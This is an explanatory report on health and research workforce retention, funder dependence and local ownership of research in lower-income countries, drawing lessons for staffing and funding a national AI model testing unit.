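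A country too small to run such a course can send people to a neighbour. All 27 doctors who trained within Africa as children's kidney specialists went home for at least two years, and only two later emigrated, according to *Lessons learned from regional training of paediatric nephrology fellows in Africa*. In Malawi, however, training doctors and nurses locally sharply raised the number of graduates but did less to retain them, according to *Tackling Malawi's medical brain drain*.

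Malawi then tried higher pay. Its Emergency Human Resources Programme started in 2004 with a six-year budget of $272 million, most of it from Britain and some from the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. *The double burden of human resource and HIV crises* reports that the country had filled only 37 percent of the physician posts and 40 percent of the nursing posts it was aiming for. The government raised public health workers' salaries by 52 percent. *External support for retention allowances* (Rohwerder, 2015) puts the raise at between 25 and 41 percent after tax.

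*Analysis of policy interventions to attract and retain nurse midwives* reports that by 2009 the number of health workers in 11 priority occupations in Malawi had risen 53 percent, from 5,453 to 8,369. That figure can't show how the money affected retention, because it combines people who stayed with people who were newly trained. The program also paid for training places and foreign volunteers. The medical charity MSF reported that the program had slowed emigration, which stood at 86 health workers in 2005. In interviews for *Retention of health workers in Malawi*, staff still called their pay poor, and a medical assistant with 11 years' service complained of earning the same as school leavers. According to the Migration Policy Institute, a Malawian doctor earned about $7,000 a year plus housing by 2012, even after the raise.

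Nurses complained about more than pay. In *Predictors of Workforce Retention Among Malawian Nurse Graduates of a Scholarship Program*, Schmiedeknecht, Perera and colleagues (2015) concluded that medical supplies, decent housing and chances of promotion may also help keep public-sector nurses.

A service bond obliges a trainee to work for a set time in return for the training. In 2001 Malawi offered to pay nurse tutors' tuition for further study if they then taught in the country's training institutions for two years. There is little evidence here of what bonds achieve on their own, but they seem weak against a large pay gap. Batista and colleagues cite a study of top students from five countries who earned $35,000 to $79,000 a year more after they emigrated. If breaking a bond carried a $30,000 penalty, for example, the extra pay from one year abroad would cover it. Bonds probably work best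 for securing two or three years of service that a government can plan around.

### Losing staff inside the country

Most of these figures measure only whether people stayed in the country, so they miss internal brain drain, in which trained people leave public institutions for better-paying employers nearby.

Suppose a health ministry has six disease statisticians who each earn $600 a month. A foreign donor opens an HIV project in the same city. The project has to show results within three years, so it needs people who can start at once and offers them $2,400. The ministry's two best statisticians take the jobs. The ministry can't match the offer because its pay scale covers the whole civil service. A year later the project has excellent data and tells the donor that it has built a strong local team. The ministry's own disease reports now arrive late and contain more mistakes, but no one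 is required to tell the donor. When the donor plans its next grant, the ministry looks too weak to manage the money, so the donor funds the project again.

Nobody here behaves badly, and the HIV patients are better off. The two statisticians are still in the country and might return to the ministry with more experience. The harm is that the donor has counted a transfer of skilled staff as new capacity. Rohwerder cites a warning that donors who pay salaries through charities may create "islands of excellence".

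Only 12 of the 40 obstetricians in Botswana worked in the public sector, where most people seek care, according to *Development and launch of the first obstetrics and gynaecology master of medicine* (2022). Six of the 40 were citizens of Botswana, and two of those six worked in public hospitals. Where doctors work within a country also matters. When Nigeria's government randomly assigned new doctors to rural communities, infant deaths there fell substantially. Batista and colleagues infer from this that poor working conditions in remote areas may hurt rural health more than emigration does.

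### Can emigration leave a country with more skilled people?

Early economists of brain drain saw emigration only as a loss. Taxpayers at home pay for a nurse's education, and another country then collects the taxes on the nurse's salary, as IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* explains. Others argue that the chance to work abroad makes training more attractive. If it draws in more additional students than the number who eventually leave, the country ends up with more skilled people than it would otherwise have had, which economists call brain gain.

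Abarcar and Theoharides tested this with Philippine nurses. In 2000 the United States made many more visas available to foreign nurses, and in 2007 it abruptly cut them back. A nurse in the United States earned about 13 times as much as a college-educated worker in the Philippines. The researchers compared Philippine provinces that had sent many nurses to the United States in 1990 with provinces that had sent few, 74 in all, before and after each change. Nursing enrolment in the provinces that had sent many rose after 2000 and fell back after 2007. An unrelated trend is unlikely to have risen and fallen at the same times in the same places.

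The visas increased nursing enrolment by 129 percent and the number of nursing graduates by 247 percent in the high-migration provinces relative to the others. For each additional nurse who left, about nine new nurses gained a licence in the Philippines. Between 2000 and 2006 the country licensed 113,775 new nurses while 26,835 left for the United States, although a former health secretary had predicted in 2003 that it would soon "be bled dry of nurses".

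The gain had drawbacks. A smaller share of graduates passed the licensing exam, and those who failed could not work as nurses at home or abroad. Most of the extra students had switched from other subjects, so other professions may have lost some potential workers.

A review by Batista and colleagues found similar effects elsewhere. When Indians' earnings in the United States rose by 10 percent because of migration, IT employment in India rose by 5.8 percent. Across 53 African countries, higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home. The review makes a good case that emigration is often less harmful than it looks, although Theoharides and another of its authors also worked on the Philippine and Indian studies it relies on heavily.

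These gains depend on colleges being able to add training places. In the Philippines, private colleges ran 85 percent of nursing programs, and many colleges that did not yet teach nursing could add it quickly. Abarcar and Theoharides warn that universities in sub-Saharan Africa may not be able to expand as easily. The gains also depend on many trainees staying, whether by choice or because they could not leave, and finding work at home that uses their skills. Batista and colleagues say most research covers large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines, and that results may differ in poorer and more fragile ones. They also note that losses can come first. When workers with degrees left eastern Europe for richer EU countries, productivity at home fell by 6 percent before firms adjusted.

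### How many AI evaluators would a country have to train?

AI evaluators are more like India's programmers than like nurses, because they can use their skills in other countries without a foreign licence. Of the top 100 scorers on the entrance exams for the Indian Institutes of Technology, 62 percent live abroad. This also happens in rich countries. Canada loses two-thirds of the software engineering graduates from its best universities.

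Britain's AI Security Institute pays some of its staff £145,000, or about $193,000, which is nearly 28 times what a Malawian doctor earned in 2012. The comparison is crude because the years and professions differ, but a 13-fold pay gap was enough to more than quadruple nursing enrolment in the Philippines. The institute itself pays a fraction of what AI companies do. Interesting work and a sense of purpose seem to keep many of its staff anyway, but this is easier when the lower salary is still enough to pay for a house.

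Brain gain could partly work for AI. Much of the software and teaching material is free, so training places can grow faster than in medicine, and most people who learn to test models in the hope of a foreign job will never get one. Emigration might well increase the number of evaluators in India. That would not necessarily help a ministry keep ten particular people, since local technology firms and donor projects want them too.

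If that team of ten loses 20 percent of its members each year, about three of the original ten will remain after five years (10 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.3). To keep the team at ten, the ministry has to hire two people a year. It will have to train more than two, because some trainees won't come back and others will take better-paid jobs. If 80 percent return, as in Fogarty's survey, and half of those join the public team, the team gains 40 percent of trainees. The ministry must then train five people a year, or 25 over five years, to keep all ten posts filled.

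| Yearly losses | Original members left after five years | New hires needed each year | Trainees needed each year, if 40 percent join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7.7 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 percent | 5.9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 20 percent | 3.3 | 2 | 5 |
| 30 percent | 1.7 | 3 | 7.5 |

The 20 percent figure is an assumption. The Pune college lost four of its 21 trained faculty over about five years, or roughly 4 percent a year. AI engineers will probably leave faster, because the Pune faculty were professors with secure government posts and few outside offers.

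Even a team that fills every post loses experience. At 20 percent annual turnover, between three and four of the ten will have been there for less than two years at any time. If the ministry has one statistician, there is a one in three chance that the same person is still there after five years. With two, the chance that at least one remains is about 55 percent. The ministry should therefore have at least two people who can do each essential task, and should write its procedures down. These estimates don't account for people leaving in groups, which may happen when a company opens an office nearby and hires four at once.

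### Would other working arrangements help?

Return fellowships have the best evidence behind them. An evaluator could spend six months at a foreign AI safety institute while the ministry holds the job open, much as TDR requires. Colleagues at home may also benefit. Fry and Ganguli compared 2,519 African scientists whose institutions received a returning Fogarty trainee with 33,016 similar scientists elsewhere. The first group later published more, especially with foreign co-authors, and won more grants. Most of the benefit did not come from papers written with the returnee, which suggests that returnees mainly introduced their colleagues to people abroad. A returning evaluator could do the same, and would know whom to call when a test gives a strange result. Host institutes may offer the best fellows a job, so the fellowship agreement should say whether they can.

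Joint appointments would let an evaluator work part of the week for the ministry and part for a university or a foreign institute. The second salary narrows the pay gap without changing the civil service pay scale. Many of Ghana's obstetricians already worked at more than one site. The ministry could get only the time and energy left over from the other job, and the evaluator would have a conflict of interest if the other employer sells AI to the government. No one has yet documented how joint appointments work for AI evaluators.

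Remote work can help or hurt. Emigrants can review a test design or check a statistical method from abroad, and Batista and colleagues found that knowledge can flow back through emigrant networks even when nobody returns. But a foreign company can also hire the ministry's best engineer without asking anyone to move. This is better for the country than emigration, because the engineer's family stays and the salary is spent locally, though the ministry still loses the engineer.

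A government could also pay evaluators more. Malawi shows that this is possible even under tight spending limits. MSF reported that its government reached a special agreement with the International Monetary Fund to raise health workers' salaries without raising pay for the whole civil service. An exception for ten engineers would cost far less than one for thousands of nurses, although other officials might resent it. The higher pay would also have to last. In Zimbabwe, donors paid health workers a monthly top-up to stay, but emigration began to rise again once donors started to withdraw the money, according to Rohwerder.

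## What happened when funders left or changed course?

Like Zimbabwe's salary top-ups, many laboratories and training programs in lower-income countries depend on a particular outside funder to continue or to choose their own work. This weakness is called funder dependence.

### How dependence forms

Dependence often starts with a grant that goes well. Suppose a university laboratory wins $500,000 a year for three years to study tuberculosis, and the money pays 12 salaries. The funder adds 8 percent for overheads, or $40,000, but electricity, accounting and repairs cost the university $100,000. The university puts off the repairs, and the laboratory's director spends much of the third year applying for the next grant. If the next funder prefers malaria, the laboratory switches to that. The health ministry sees a good laboratory that someone else pays for, so it spends its own money elsewhere,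 and ten years later the laboratory still has no line in the national budget.

Witter, Palmer and colleagues' *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (2024) found that bodies such as the Global Fund and Gavi, which finances vaccines, gave recipient governments a formal say but in practice answered to their funders. These bodies also tracked money more closely than they tracked whether national health systems improved. The study drew on interviews, meetings and a survey with 335 participants in 66 countries. It rests largely on the opinions of insiders, who disagreed about much else.

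South Africa depends on foreign funders much more for health research than for research overall. The country spends about 0.62 percent of its GDP on research and development, according to Inside Education, and the government wants to reach 1.5 percent by 2030. Foreign funders supply 17.3 percent of the total, according to *US funding cuts put R2.5bn SA sci-tech research at risk* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC), the largest local funder of health research, wrote in a call for grant applications that foreign sources, particularly American ones, pay for most of the country's health research (SAMRC, 2025). NIH alone gave more than R800 million a year, or roughly $47 million, according to Spotlight's *Fears grow for R800 million cut to US funding of medical research* (2025). The South African government gave the SAMRC about the same amount, R833 million,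 in 2024/25.

Rwanda depended even more on external funders, though the available figure is for HIV services, not research. By 2014 its HIV programs cost nearly $200 million a year, and external funders paid 80 percent of that, according to *Improving health outcomes through concurrent HIV program scale-up and health system development*.

### The American cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025 the new US administration suspended most foreign aid. Within five weeks it had sent termination notices to nearly all staff at USAID, the US aid agency. It also cancelled more than 5,000 USAID grants and contracts, according to *US Public Health and Biomedical Research Institutions Help Keep the World Safe*. The cuts also disrupted PEPFAR, because USAID had handled 60 percent of its direct aid to countries in 2023, according to *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*. PEPFAR later received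 a partial waiver for HIV treatment and for preventing transmission from mother to child. *The HIV/AIDS response as we knew it is over* reports that the administration also closed seven of the 15 branches in the US government's global HIV and tuberculosis division.

Two further US decisions then hurt South Africa. In February, President Trump ordered agencies to halt aid to the country because he objected to its land law and its genocide case against Israel, neither of which concerned the quality of its research. In May, NIH changed its rules on subawards, the payments an American university makes to a foreign partner from its own NIH grant. For new and renewed grants, foreign partners would have to apply to NIH themselves. Most American money for South African health research had arrived as subawards, according to Spotlight's *SAMRC rolls out rescue grants* (2026). In June, NIH opened a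 temporary route for trials already under way.

US funding cuts did large early damage in South Africa. Universities reported that the cuts had hit at least 35 programs worth R1.5 billion at 11 institutions, and 1,771 positions at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), according to Medical Brief. GroundUp's *Wits scrambles to lessen fallout from Trump's funding cuts* describes seven terminated NIH studies at the university's health consortium. NIH later reinstated the five led by researchers elsewhere, on condition that they exclude the South Africans.

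In August 2025 the SAMRC announced a rescue fund of about R600 million. The national treasury supplied around R400 million, and the Gates Foundation and Wellcome gave R100 million each. The SAMRC received 102 applications, but 28 applicants withdrew because their American funding had come back. It approved 59 of the remaining 74. Most of the 15 projects it left out had not started, so the fund mainly saved existing work. Candice Roux, who helped run the fund, told Spotlight that applicants were often unsure whether their American grants still existed.

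Direct NIH grants to South African groups fell from $44 million in 2024 to $34 million in 2025. By 6 April 2026, about halfway through the American fiscal year, NIH had awarded them $5.9 million. Some of that drop may be due to the timing of NIH's awards. The total loss is unknown because NIH's public database does not show subawards.

NIH lifted its ban on research in South Africa in August 2026, after nearly 18 months. *NIH Lifts Ban On Research In South Africa* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the NIH director's argument that research grants are not foreign aid. Projects still have to pass a State Department review and offer knowledge that could benefit Americans' health. By the time the ban ended, the Desmond Tutu HIV Centre, which NIH had largely funded, had laid off staff. The centre's director, Linda-Gail Bekker, said in *World's Largest Research Funder Lifts Ban On South Africa* (Human, 2026)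 that American trial networks had not confirmed whether the next round would include South Africa. The NIH memo that lifted the ban also ended Fogarty's research training for South Africans, on the grounds that the country is too rich. In October 2026 Mzekandaba reported that a government working group still counted nearly R2.5 billion of research and more than 2,000 research posts as at risk. The rescue fund equals about a quarter of the R2.5 billion.

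Disease surveillance also suffered in poorer countries. In March 2025 the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said aid cuts had hampered the collection and transport of samples during the Democratic Republic of the Congo's mpox outbreak, Newsday reported. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which many governments use as their main source of health data, stopped. USAID had supported these household surveys in over 90 countries. *When health data go dark* notes that nobody could approve new users of the existing data, because the staff who did so worked in the United States.

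The effect on field epidemiology training is harder to measure. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* reports that the administration cancelled or suspended projects in global health security, the budget area for detecting and containing outbreaks. CDC, which had helped to build many of the training programs, also lost expertise. Christopher Braden, a senior CDC official, said in November 2026 that the end of USAID had removed half of CDC's malaria control funding. *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities* (Davis, 2026) reports that CDC then broke up its division for malaria and parasitic diseases, moved some of the work elsewhere and kept a core malaria group. Even a ministry with its own trained staff may have lost the people it used to call for advice.

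### The African Academy of Sciences, 2021

Funders can also leave because the institution they chose runs into trouble. In 2015 the African Academy of Sciences, based in Kenya, helped set up a platform to manage international research grants. A year later Wellcome handed it two large programs, DELTAS and H3Africa, according to Research Professional News' *African Academy of Sciences governance row raises concerns*. Wellcome wanted African institutions to manage more of the money it spent in Africa.

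The platform soon outgrew its host. *Major research on hold in African Academy of Sciences crisis* (Nakweya, 2022) reports, citing insiders, that the platform's budget exceeded the academy's endowment, and quotes a former employee who described it as "an organisation within an organisation". The academy's governing council fell out with senior managers over pay and decisions made without consulting it. In September 2020 the council hired Deloitte to examine ten years of accounts. Deloitte found that some senior managers' salaries rose by up to 38 percent in 2018, although the council's limit was 5 percent. A second audit identified a potential instance of fraud. The platform's director denied having inflated salaries.

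In July 2021 several funders withdrew their programs from the academy, which laid off nearly half of its roughly 100 staff. Wellcome hired the accounting firm PwC Kenya to administer existing grants, but the second round of DELTAS, due to start in January 2021, stalled. The Consortium for Advanced Research Training in Africa could not admit 25 new PhD fellows. More than 18 months after the round was due to start, one grant winner told Research Professional News that their project had been cutting-edge when they applied but that they were now "also-rans" (*Researchers in limbo as millions in grants promised by UK-based funders delayed*).

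Wellcome could have paid the winners through its own grant system, but it refused because it believed strongly that an Africa-based organization should manage the money. It helped to create the Science for Africa Foundation in Nairobi and, according to a Wellcome statement, promised it more than £6.5 million in core funding over five years. The foundation hired many of the academy's former senior managers, most of them into the same jobs. It did not answer when Nakweya asked how it would avoid the academy's problems.

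DELTAS resumed in 2023, two years late, with $70 million for 14 consortia (Wellcome's *Grants awarded*), an average of $5 million each, down from about $9 million in the first phase. The grants remained under African management, but the delay hurt researchers who had no part in the dispute. Agreeing in advance on who would pay them if the academy could not might have shortened the delay considerably.

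### Rwanda's Human Resources for Health Program

In 2011 Rwanda's health ministry proposed an eight-year, $151.8 million program to train doctors, nurses and hospital managers. American universities would send teachers to work alongside Rwandan faculty, and Rwandan graduates would gradually replace the visiting teachers. The ministry would manage the program and take over its costs as the economy grew. PEPFAR began funding the program in 2012.

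In 2015 PEPFAR decided to concentrate on the places and groups with the most HIV. It concluded that the Rwandan program no longer fit this strategy and made its last payment in 2017, two years before the planned end. The program received just under $100 million from abroad, about 60 percent of it from the United States, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of PEPFAR's Contribution (2012–2017) to Rwanda's Human Resources for Health Program*.

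By most counts the program was succeeding. Rwanda had 150 specialist doctors in 2011 and more than 500 in 2018, and nurses with advanced degrees increased from under 800 to over 5,000 (Miceli 2020, *PEPFAR's Investments in Rwanda Helped Boost Health Workforce*). But specialists take years to train, so the graduates of 2016 to 2018 had enrolled in the program's first three years, and the evaluators could not yet tell how the smaller budget would affect later classes. They found that the University of Rwanda had not had enough time to learn to update its courses and teaching methods without help. A 2016 review had called for better planning for the years after the grants, but PEPFAR had already decided to stop.

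The program did not close. *The Human Resources for Health Program in Rwanda*, a 2019 reply to critics by two of the program's supporters, reports that the ministry cut its targets to fit what it and the Global Fund could pay. One of the critics had pointed out that costs would keep rising as foreign money fell, because a larger faculty needs more salaries.

The evaluation has limits. CDC paid for it, and CDC and the State Department requested it in 2018, after PEPFAR funding had ended. Nobody had collected the district-level data that could have shown whether patients did better. The committee blamed the program's design and management as well as the loss of funding. It also doubted that even the original timeline was long enough, since the first graduates would need to practise before training the next generation (National Academies' *Multilingual Summary for Evaluation of PEPFAR's Contribution*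 (2020)).

### Epidemiology programs on national budgets

The clearest cases of a donor-backed function moving onto a national budget are in field epidemiology training. *Advancing institutionalization and sustainability of field epidemiology training programs* (Khader, Al-waleedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Amman where 28 officials, program directors and graduates from nine countries compared their programs.

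| Country | Where the program sits | Who pays | Accredited | Career path for graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | National medical specialty | Government | No | Strong |
| Iraq | Health ministry's epidemiology department | Government | Yes | Civil service posts |
| Morocco | Government-backed program | Government | Yes | Not clearly documented |
| Tunisia | Health ministry | No lasting government funding | No | Not defined |
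| Pakistan | Split between levels of government | Mixed, reliant on donors | Yes | Limited |
| Yemen | National public health institute | Mostly donors | No | Not defined |

Jordan started its epidemiology program in 1998 and made it part of the training for specialists in community medicine. Residents spend two years in the program and two in clinical rotations. Graduates now lead nearly all of the health ministry's directorates, so the officials who argue for the program's budget know what it does. Iraq, an upper-middle-income country, placed its program in the ministry's epidemiology department and created defined civil service jobs for graduates.

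Being based in a ministry has not secured lasting government funding for Tunisia's program. Accreditation does not seem to be decisive either, since Jordan's program continues without it and Pakistan's accredited program still relies on donors. The programs that last have a budget line, and the two that offer the most secure careers also have jobs waiting for graduates. The causation may run the other way, though, because a government that values epidemiologists is more likely to fund both the training and the jobs. Most of the participants worked in the programs they were describing. It is unclear how much foreign money Jordan, Iraq and Morocco once received or how quickly it ended, so none of them clearly shows what happens when funders leave suddenly.

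### Which protections have evidence behind them?

Having several funders helps only if they can make separate decisions. The reproductive health institute at Wits had three funders, USAID, CDC and NIH, but the US government controlled them all. At the African Academy of Sciences, the Gates Foundation closed many of its grants "alongside other funders". Rwanda did better because the Global Fund stayed when PEPFAR left. But the Global Fund and Gavi get most of their money from the G7 countries, almost all of which have announced aid cuts, according to the Center for Global Development's *Gavi and the Global Fund Replenishments*. The evidence that having independent funders protects institutions is moderate.

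Core funding pays staff between studies, so it should also cushion the loss of a funder. American agencies supplied 28 percent of the SAMRC's expected income for 2025/26, but the council also had a state allocation of R880 million and could organize a rescue for others. The Desmond Tutu HIV Centre had much less to fall back on. The two organizations are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Core funding from abroad can also end. Wellcome's grant to the Science for Africa Foundation, for example, provides about £1.3 million a year for five years.

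An endowment is money that an institution invests so that the returns can pay its costs. At a payout of 4 percent a year, a unit that costs $400,000 annually needs a $10 million endowment. The African Academy of Sciences had an endowment and still laid off nearly half its staff. None of these cases shows an endowment sustaining an institution after a funder left.

Under scheduled co-financing, the government's share of the cost rises each year until the donor can leave. Rwanda's plan relied on this, but the donor left before the government was ready. A schedule protects a program only if it also binds the donor. The Center for Global Development has proposed that Gavi and the Global Fund revise their co-financing rules and put more of their money through national budgets, but the evidence from these cases is weak.

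The most direct evidence, from Jordan and Iraq, favors permanent civil service posts, but it comes from one small workshop. Civil service pay may still be too low to keep engineers. The posts also depend on a working state. Yemen's program belongs to a national institute, but war has left it reliant on foreign aid.

A government that can find money quickly also seems to offer protection when a funder leaves. South Africa's treasury supplied about two-thirds of the country's rescue fund. A poorer country would struggle to do this, especially if the same donor had stopped funding its hospitals too.

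### What should an AI testing unit put in the national budget?

A unit that tests AI models has one-off costs, such as training staff and writing its first set of questions, and annual costs. A donor can pay the one-off costs and leave without undoing the work. The government should pay the annual costs from the first year, at least for essential tests.

Suppose a unit has ten posts costing $30,000 each. In the first year the government could spend $120,000 on four permanent posts, with two people for each of the essential tasks of running the tests and analysing the results. It should also pay for access to the models, at perhaps $25,000, because developers replace their models often and the unit has to repeat its tests on each new version. Another $15,000 could cover secure storage for test questions, transcripts and account details, so that no foreign office can lock the unit out of its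 own records, as happened with the household surveys. If a donor pays for the other six posts and leaves after a year, the four remaining people can still check whether the latest version of a clinic chatbot recommends dangerous doses, whereas the testing would stop if the donor had paid for all ten posts.

The other six posts can move onto the budget two at a time, so that the government pays for all ten by the fourth year. Until then, donor contracts should require enough notice for the ministry to request money in its next annual budget.

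Foreign fellowships, travel and expensive hacking tests can wait for outside money, because the unit can pause them without losing its basic skills. The unit can probably put off buying its own computing hardware the longest. It can rent machines when it needs them, while donated hardware would bring repair and electricity bills the ministry had not planned for.

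## Who set the agenda and owned the results?

A program can have secure funding and well-trained staff and still do research that outsiders control. Local ownership means that national institutions control the priorities, money, data and credit. Most funders now promise it, and five checks help test that promise: who chooses the research question, who holds the money, who keeps the data and samples, who is listed as an author, and who can say no.

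Suppose a foreign university and a national laboratory study malaria together. The university writes the proposal to fit a funder's call, receives the grant and pays the laboratory to collect 5,000 blood samples. It ships the samples home, and its student and professor are listed first and last on the paper. The laboratory earns some income and its staff gain practice, but it could not object without losing the project to a rival. The project fails all five checks, even if everyone was friendly and the science was good.

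*Progress and challenges in decolonizing global health research partnerships* reports that researchers in lower-income countries sometimes have no part in conceiving a project. Recipient countries are also outnumbered on the boards of the large health funds. They hold a quarter of the seats on Gavi's board and five of the 20 votes at the Global Fund, according to *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism* (Lambin, Yeates and colleagues, 2025). Donors and recipients must both agree to contentious decisions at the Global Fund, so either side can block them, but only the donors can take their money elsewhere.

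### Who signed the papers

The first author of a biomedical paper has usually done most of the daily work, and the last author has usually led the research. Both positions matter a great deal when a scientist applies for a job or grant.

*Who is telling the story?* (Mbaye, Gebeyehu and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,182 papers reporting research done in Africa on six infectious diseases. Africa-based scientists were first authors on 49.8 percent of the 1,109 papers that had at least one author at an African institution, and last authors on 41.3 percent. On the 77 Ebola papers, the shares were 29 and 23 percent. Salmonella research, which acknowledged outside funding least often, had the highest shares, at 71 and 64 percent. Across all six diseases, less than 10 percent of the acknowledged funding came from African sources.

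*Stuck in the middle* (Hedt-Gauthier, Jeufack and colleagues, 2019) looked more broadly at health research in sub-Saharan Africa, covering 7,100 papers from 2014 to 2016. About 53 percent of first authors came from the country the paper was about, and 13.5 percent of papers had no author from that country. *Global health collaborative research* notes that African authors fared worst when they worked with partners from the United States, Canada and Europe. It also describes a review of 1,593 papers on randomized trials, in which researchers from lower-income countries led least often when rich countries paid and most often when lower-income countries did. Who pays seems to affect who gets credit, though rich countries may also fund the kinds of trial that their own specialists tend to lead.

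Local researchers' share of first and last authorships has been rising. In herpes research in lower-income countries, their share of first authorships rose from 25 percent in 2000–2004 to 65 percent in 2015–2020, and their share of last authorships from 26 to 59 percent, according to *A review of authorship in herpes simplex virus type-2 (HSV-2) research*. On papers from Fogarty's grants, local researchers made up 63 percent of first authors and 47 percent of last authors by 2020, according to *Authorship of Publications Supported by NCI-Funded Grants Involving Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. *A bibliometric analysis of COVID-19 research in Africa* found that African institutions supplied 78.5 percent of first authors and 63.5 percent of last authors on COVID-19 papers about Africa, but nearly half of the papers with African first authors did not report original research. Local authorship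 has lagged in cancer research. Among 5,303 papers with international co-authors in *Cancer research across Africa*, scientists based in sub-Saharan Africa were first authors on 42 percent and last authors on 30 percent.

These counts are only a rough measure of ownership. They are based on where authors work, so a British scientist posted to Kenya counts as African. They also don't measure who chose the research question, and a foreign professor may offer a local colleague first authorship of a paper that the colleague had little say in.

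### The Kenyan doctors who sued KEMRI

Six Kenyan doctors worked as clinical researchers at the KEMRI-Wellcome program in Kilifi while studying for doctorates. In 2010 they complained that the program treated them worse than its white staff, and managers suspended them. KEMRI soon lifted the suspension, but the two sides could not agree on terms for a return. A Labour Ministry conciliator found the doctors' forced leave unwarranted and recommended that they go back to work. KEMRI rejected the findings, and in December 2011 the doctors went to court.

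Six doctors who sued the Kenya Medical Research Institute (KEMRI) said that the program paid Africans less, kept them out of senior posts and let others take credit for their work. Their evidence included Wellcome's funding rules, which required applicants to four fellowship schemes to have a "relevant connection" to the European Economic Area, according to the Industrial Court of Kenya's *Dr. Samson Gwer & 5 others v Kenya Medical Research Institute* (2014). On 18 July 2014 the court found that KEMRI had discriminated against the doctors and awarded each of them five million shillings, about $60,000 by Nordling's estimate in SciDev.Net. It also ruled that they were entitled to see the results of their research and to receive credit for it.

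In *Kenya Medical Research Institute v Gwer & 8 others* (2019), the Court of Appeal of Kenya overturned the ruling in the doctors' favour. The judges found that the trial judge had overlooked KEMRI's 210-page reply and should have heard witnesses in person. They also accepted that KEMRI did not employ the foreign researchers, whose home universities set their pay. In January 2020, the Supreme Court of Kenya dismissed the doctors' final appeal in *Gwer & 5 others v Kenya Medical Research Institute & 3 others* (2020), because they had not produced enough evidence of discrimination to require KEMRI to answer the claim. The Global Campus of Human Rights objected that in the Court of Appeal's ruling "contract law appears to trump human rights".

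Wellcome and Oxford University, which ran the program with KEMRI, were never in court. Elliott, who interviewed five of the six doctors, explains in *Transnational Scientific Projects and Racial Politics* that under agreements between the British and Kenyan governments, Wellcome and Oxford worked through KEMRI and had no separate legal existence in Kenya. So the doctors could sue only KEMRI, which did not control the foreigners' contracts. A partnership can split responsibility this way without anyone planning to avoid it.

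The program's leadership did change, though slowly. In July 2017 Oxford's website listed 14 principal investigators in Kilifi, one of whom was Kenyan. In October 2025 the partners appointed Edwine Barasa as the program's first African executive director. *From research officer to executive director* (Muchangi, 2025) reports that Barasa joined in 2009 as an assistant research officer, one of the lowest professional grades. There is no direct evidence that the lawsuit contributed to this change. The money still comes from Britain. *KEMRI Signs Landmark GBP 91 Million Partnership with Wellcome* (NACOSTI, 2025) reports that Wellcome and Oxford have promised up to £91 million over seven years, or about £13 million a year.

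### Ebola samples and H3Africa's rules

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, foreign teams helped run many of the diagnostic laboratories. *Challenges to biobanking in LMICs during COVID-19* reports that laboratories and agencies shipped more than 50,000 samples, including patients' blood, out of the region without state authorization or proper consent. WHO later tried to inventory the samples, but some countries, most of them rich, refused to cooperate. Scientists in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone could not get the samples for their own research. African Arguments' *Insiders Insight* notes that many patients told a reporter for The Telegraph they would have consented if anyone had asked.

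Sierra Leone and Britain also showed that samples can be sent abroad on better terms. In 2015 Public Health England, then a British government agency, took about 9,955 leftover samples to the UK with the Sierra Leone government's approval. Under the arrangement described in *The Ministry of Health and Sanitation, Sierra Leone*, the agency looks after the samples, but the ministry still owns them and their data. *Secure specimen transfer from Ebola Biobank to the UK* reports that an export permit set the terms of the transfer and that the remaining samples stayed in Sierra Leone. The ministry passes the check on keeping samples because it legally owns them, but its scientists still depend on a freezer in another country.

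Sierra Leone's medicines regulator then wrote rules for clinical trials. Anyone who wants to export samples needs a permit, proof of patients' consent and a written transfer agreement. Exporters must also report each year what they learned from the samples, according to *Regulating clinical trials in a resource-limited setting*. The reporting rule may be the most useful, because a country can approve an export and never hear the results.

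H3Africa, the African genetics program, wrote its rules in advance. Its data timetable gives research teams two months to check their data, followed by nine months in which H3Africa's own computing network stores it (H3Africa (2020)). Outside scientists can then apply to use the data but may not publish from it for another 12 months. The African teams therefore have 23 months after they finish generating data before outsiders can publish from it. For stored DNA, the rules in H3Africa (2021) have an access committee give priority for three years to applicants who will work with African researchers. H3Africa's funding has ended, but the committee still operates and is becoming a wider African body (H3Africa (2025)). The long-term data archive is in Europe, but its location matters less because the committee still decides who gets access.

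### Indonesia and the bird flu viruses

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. By the end of 2006, it had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. For decades, governments had sent free flu samples to a few WHO-linked laboratories, mostly in rich countries. These laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and prepared strains for vaccine companies. The companies owned the vaccines they made, and rich governments could reserve most of the doses.

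Around the end of 2006, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian H5N1 strain without the country's agreement. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories. *Challenges in biobank governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* recounts that in 2007 Indonesia refused to share them without a legally binding agreement on benefits and intellectual property. Supari argued that a 1992 biodiversity treaty gave states rights over their own biological resources, including viruses. Critics replied that withholding samples put everyone at risk, starting with Indonesians.

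WHO's members negotiated for four years while Indonesia shared very few samples. A flu pandemic in 2009 strengthened Indonesia's case, because rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. In May 2011 the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework at the World Health Assembly. Under it, countries quickly share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use WHO's laboratory network together pay half of its running costs, a share that came to about $28 million a year. Vaccine makers that receive the viruses also sign contracts with WHO, choosing at least two commitments from a list. They can, for example, donate at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserve that share for WHO at an affordable price.

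A country can bargain with much richer ones if it has something they need. Indonesia's vaccine industry could not match theirs, but only Indonesia could supply the viruses that were killing its people. South Africa and Botswana shared the Omicron genomes without bargaining, and other countries responded by closing their borders.

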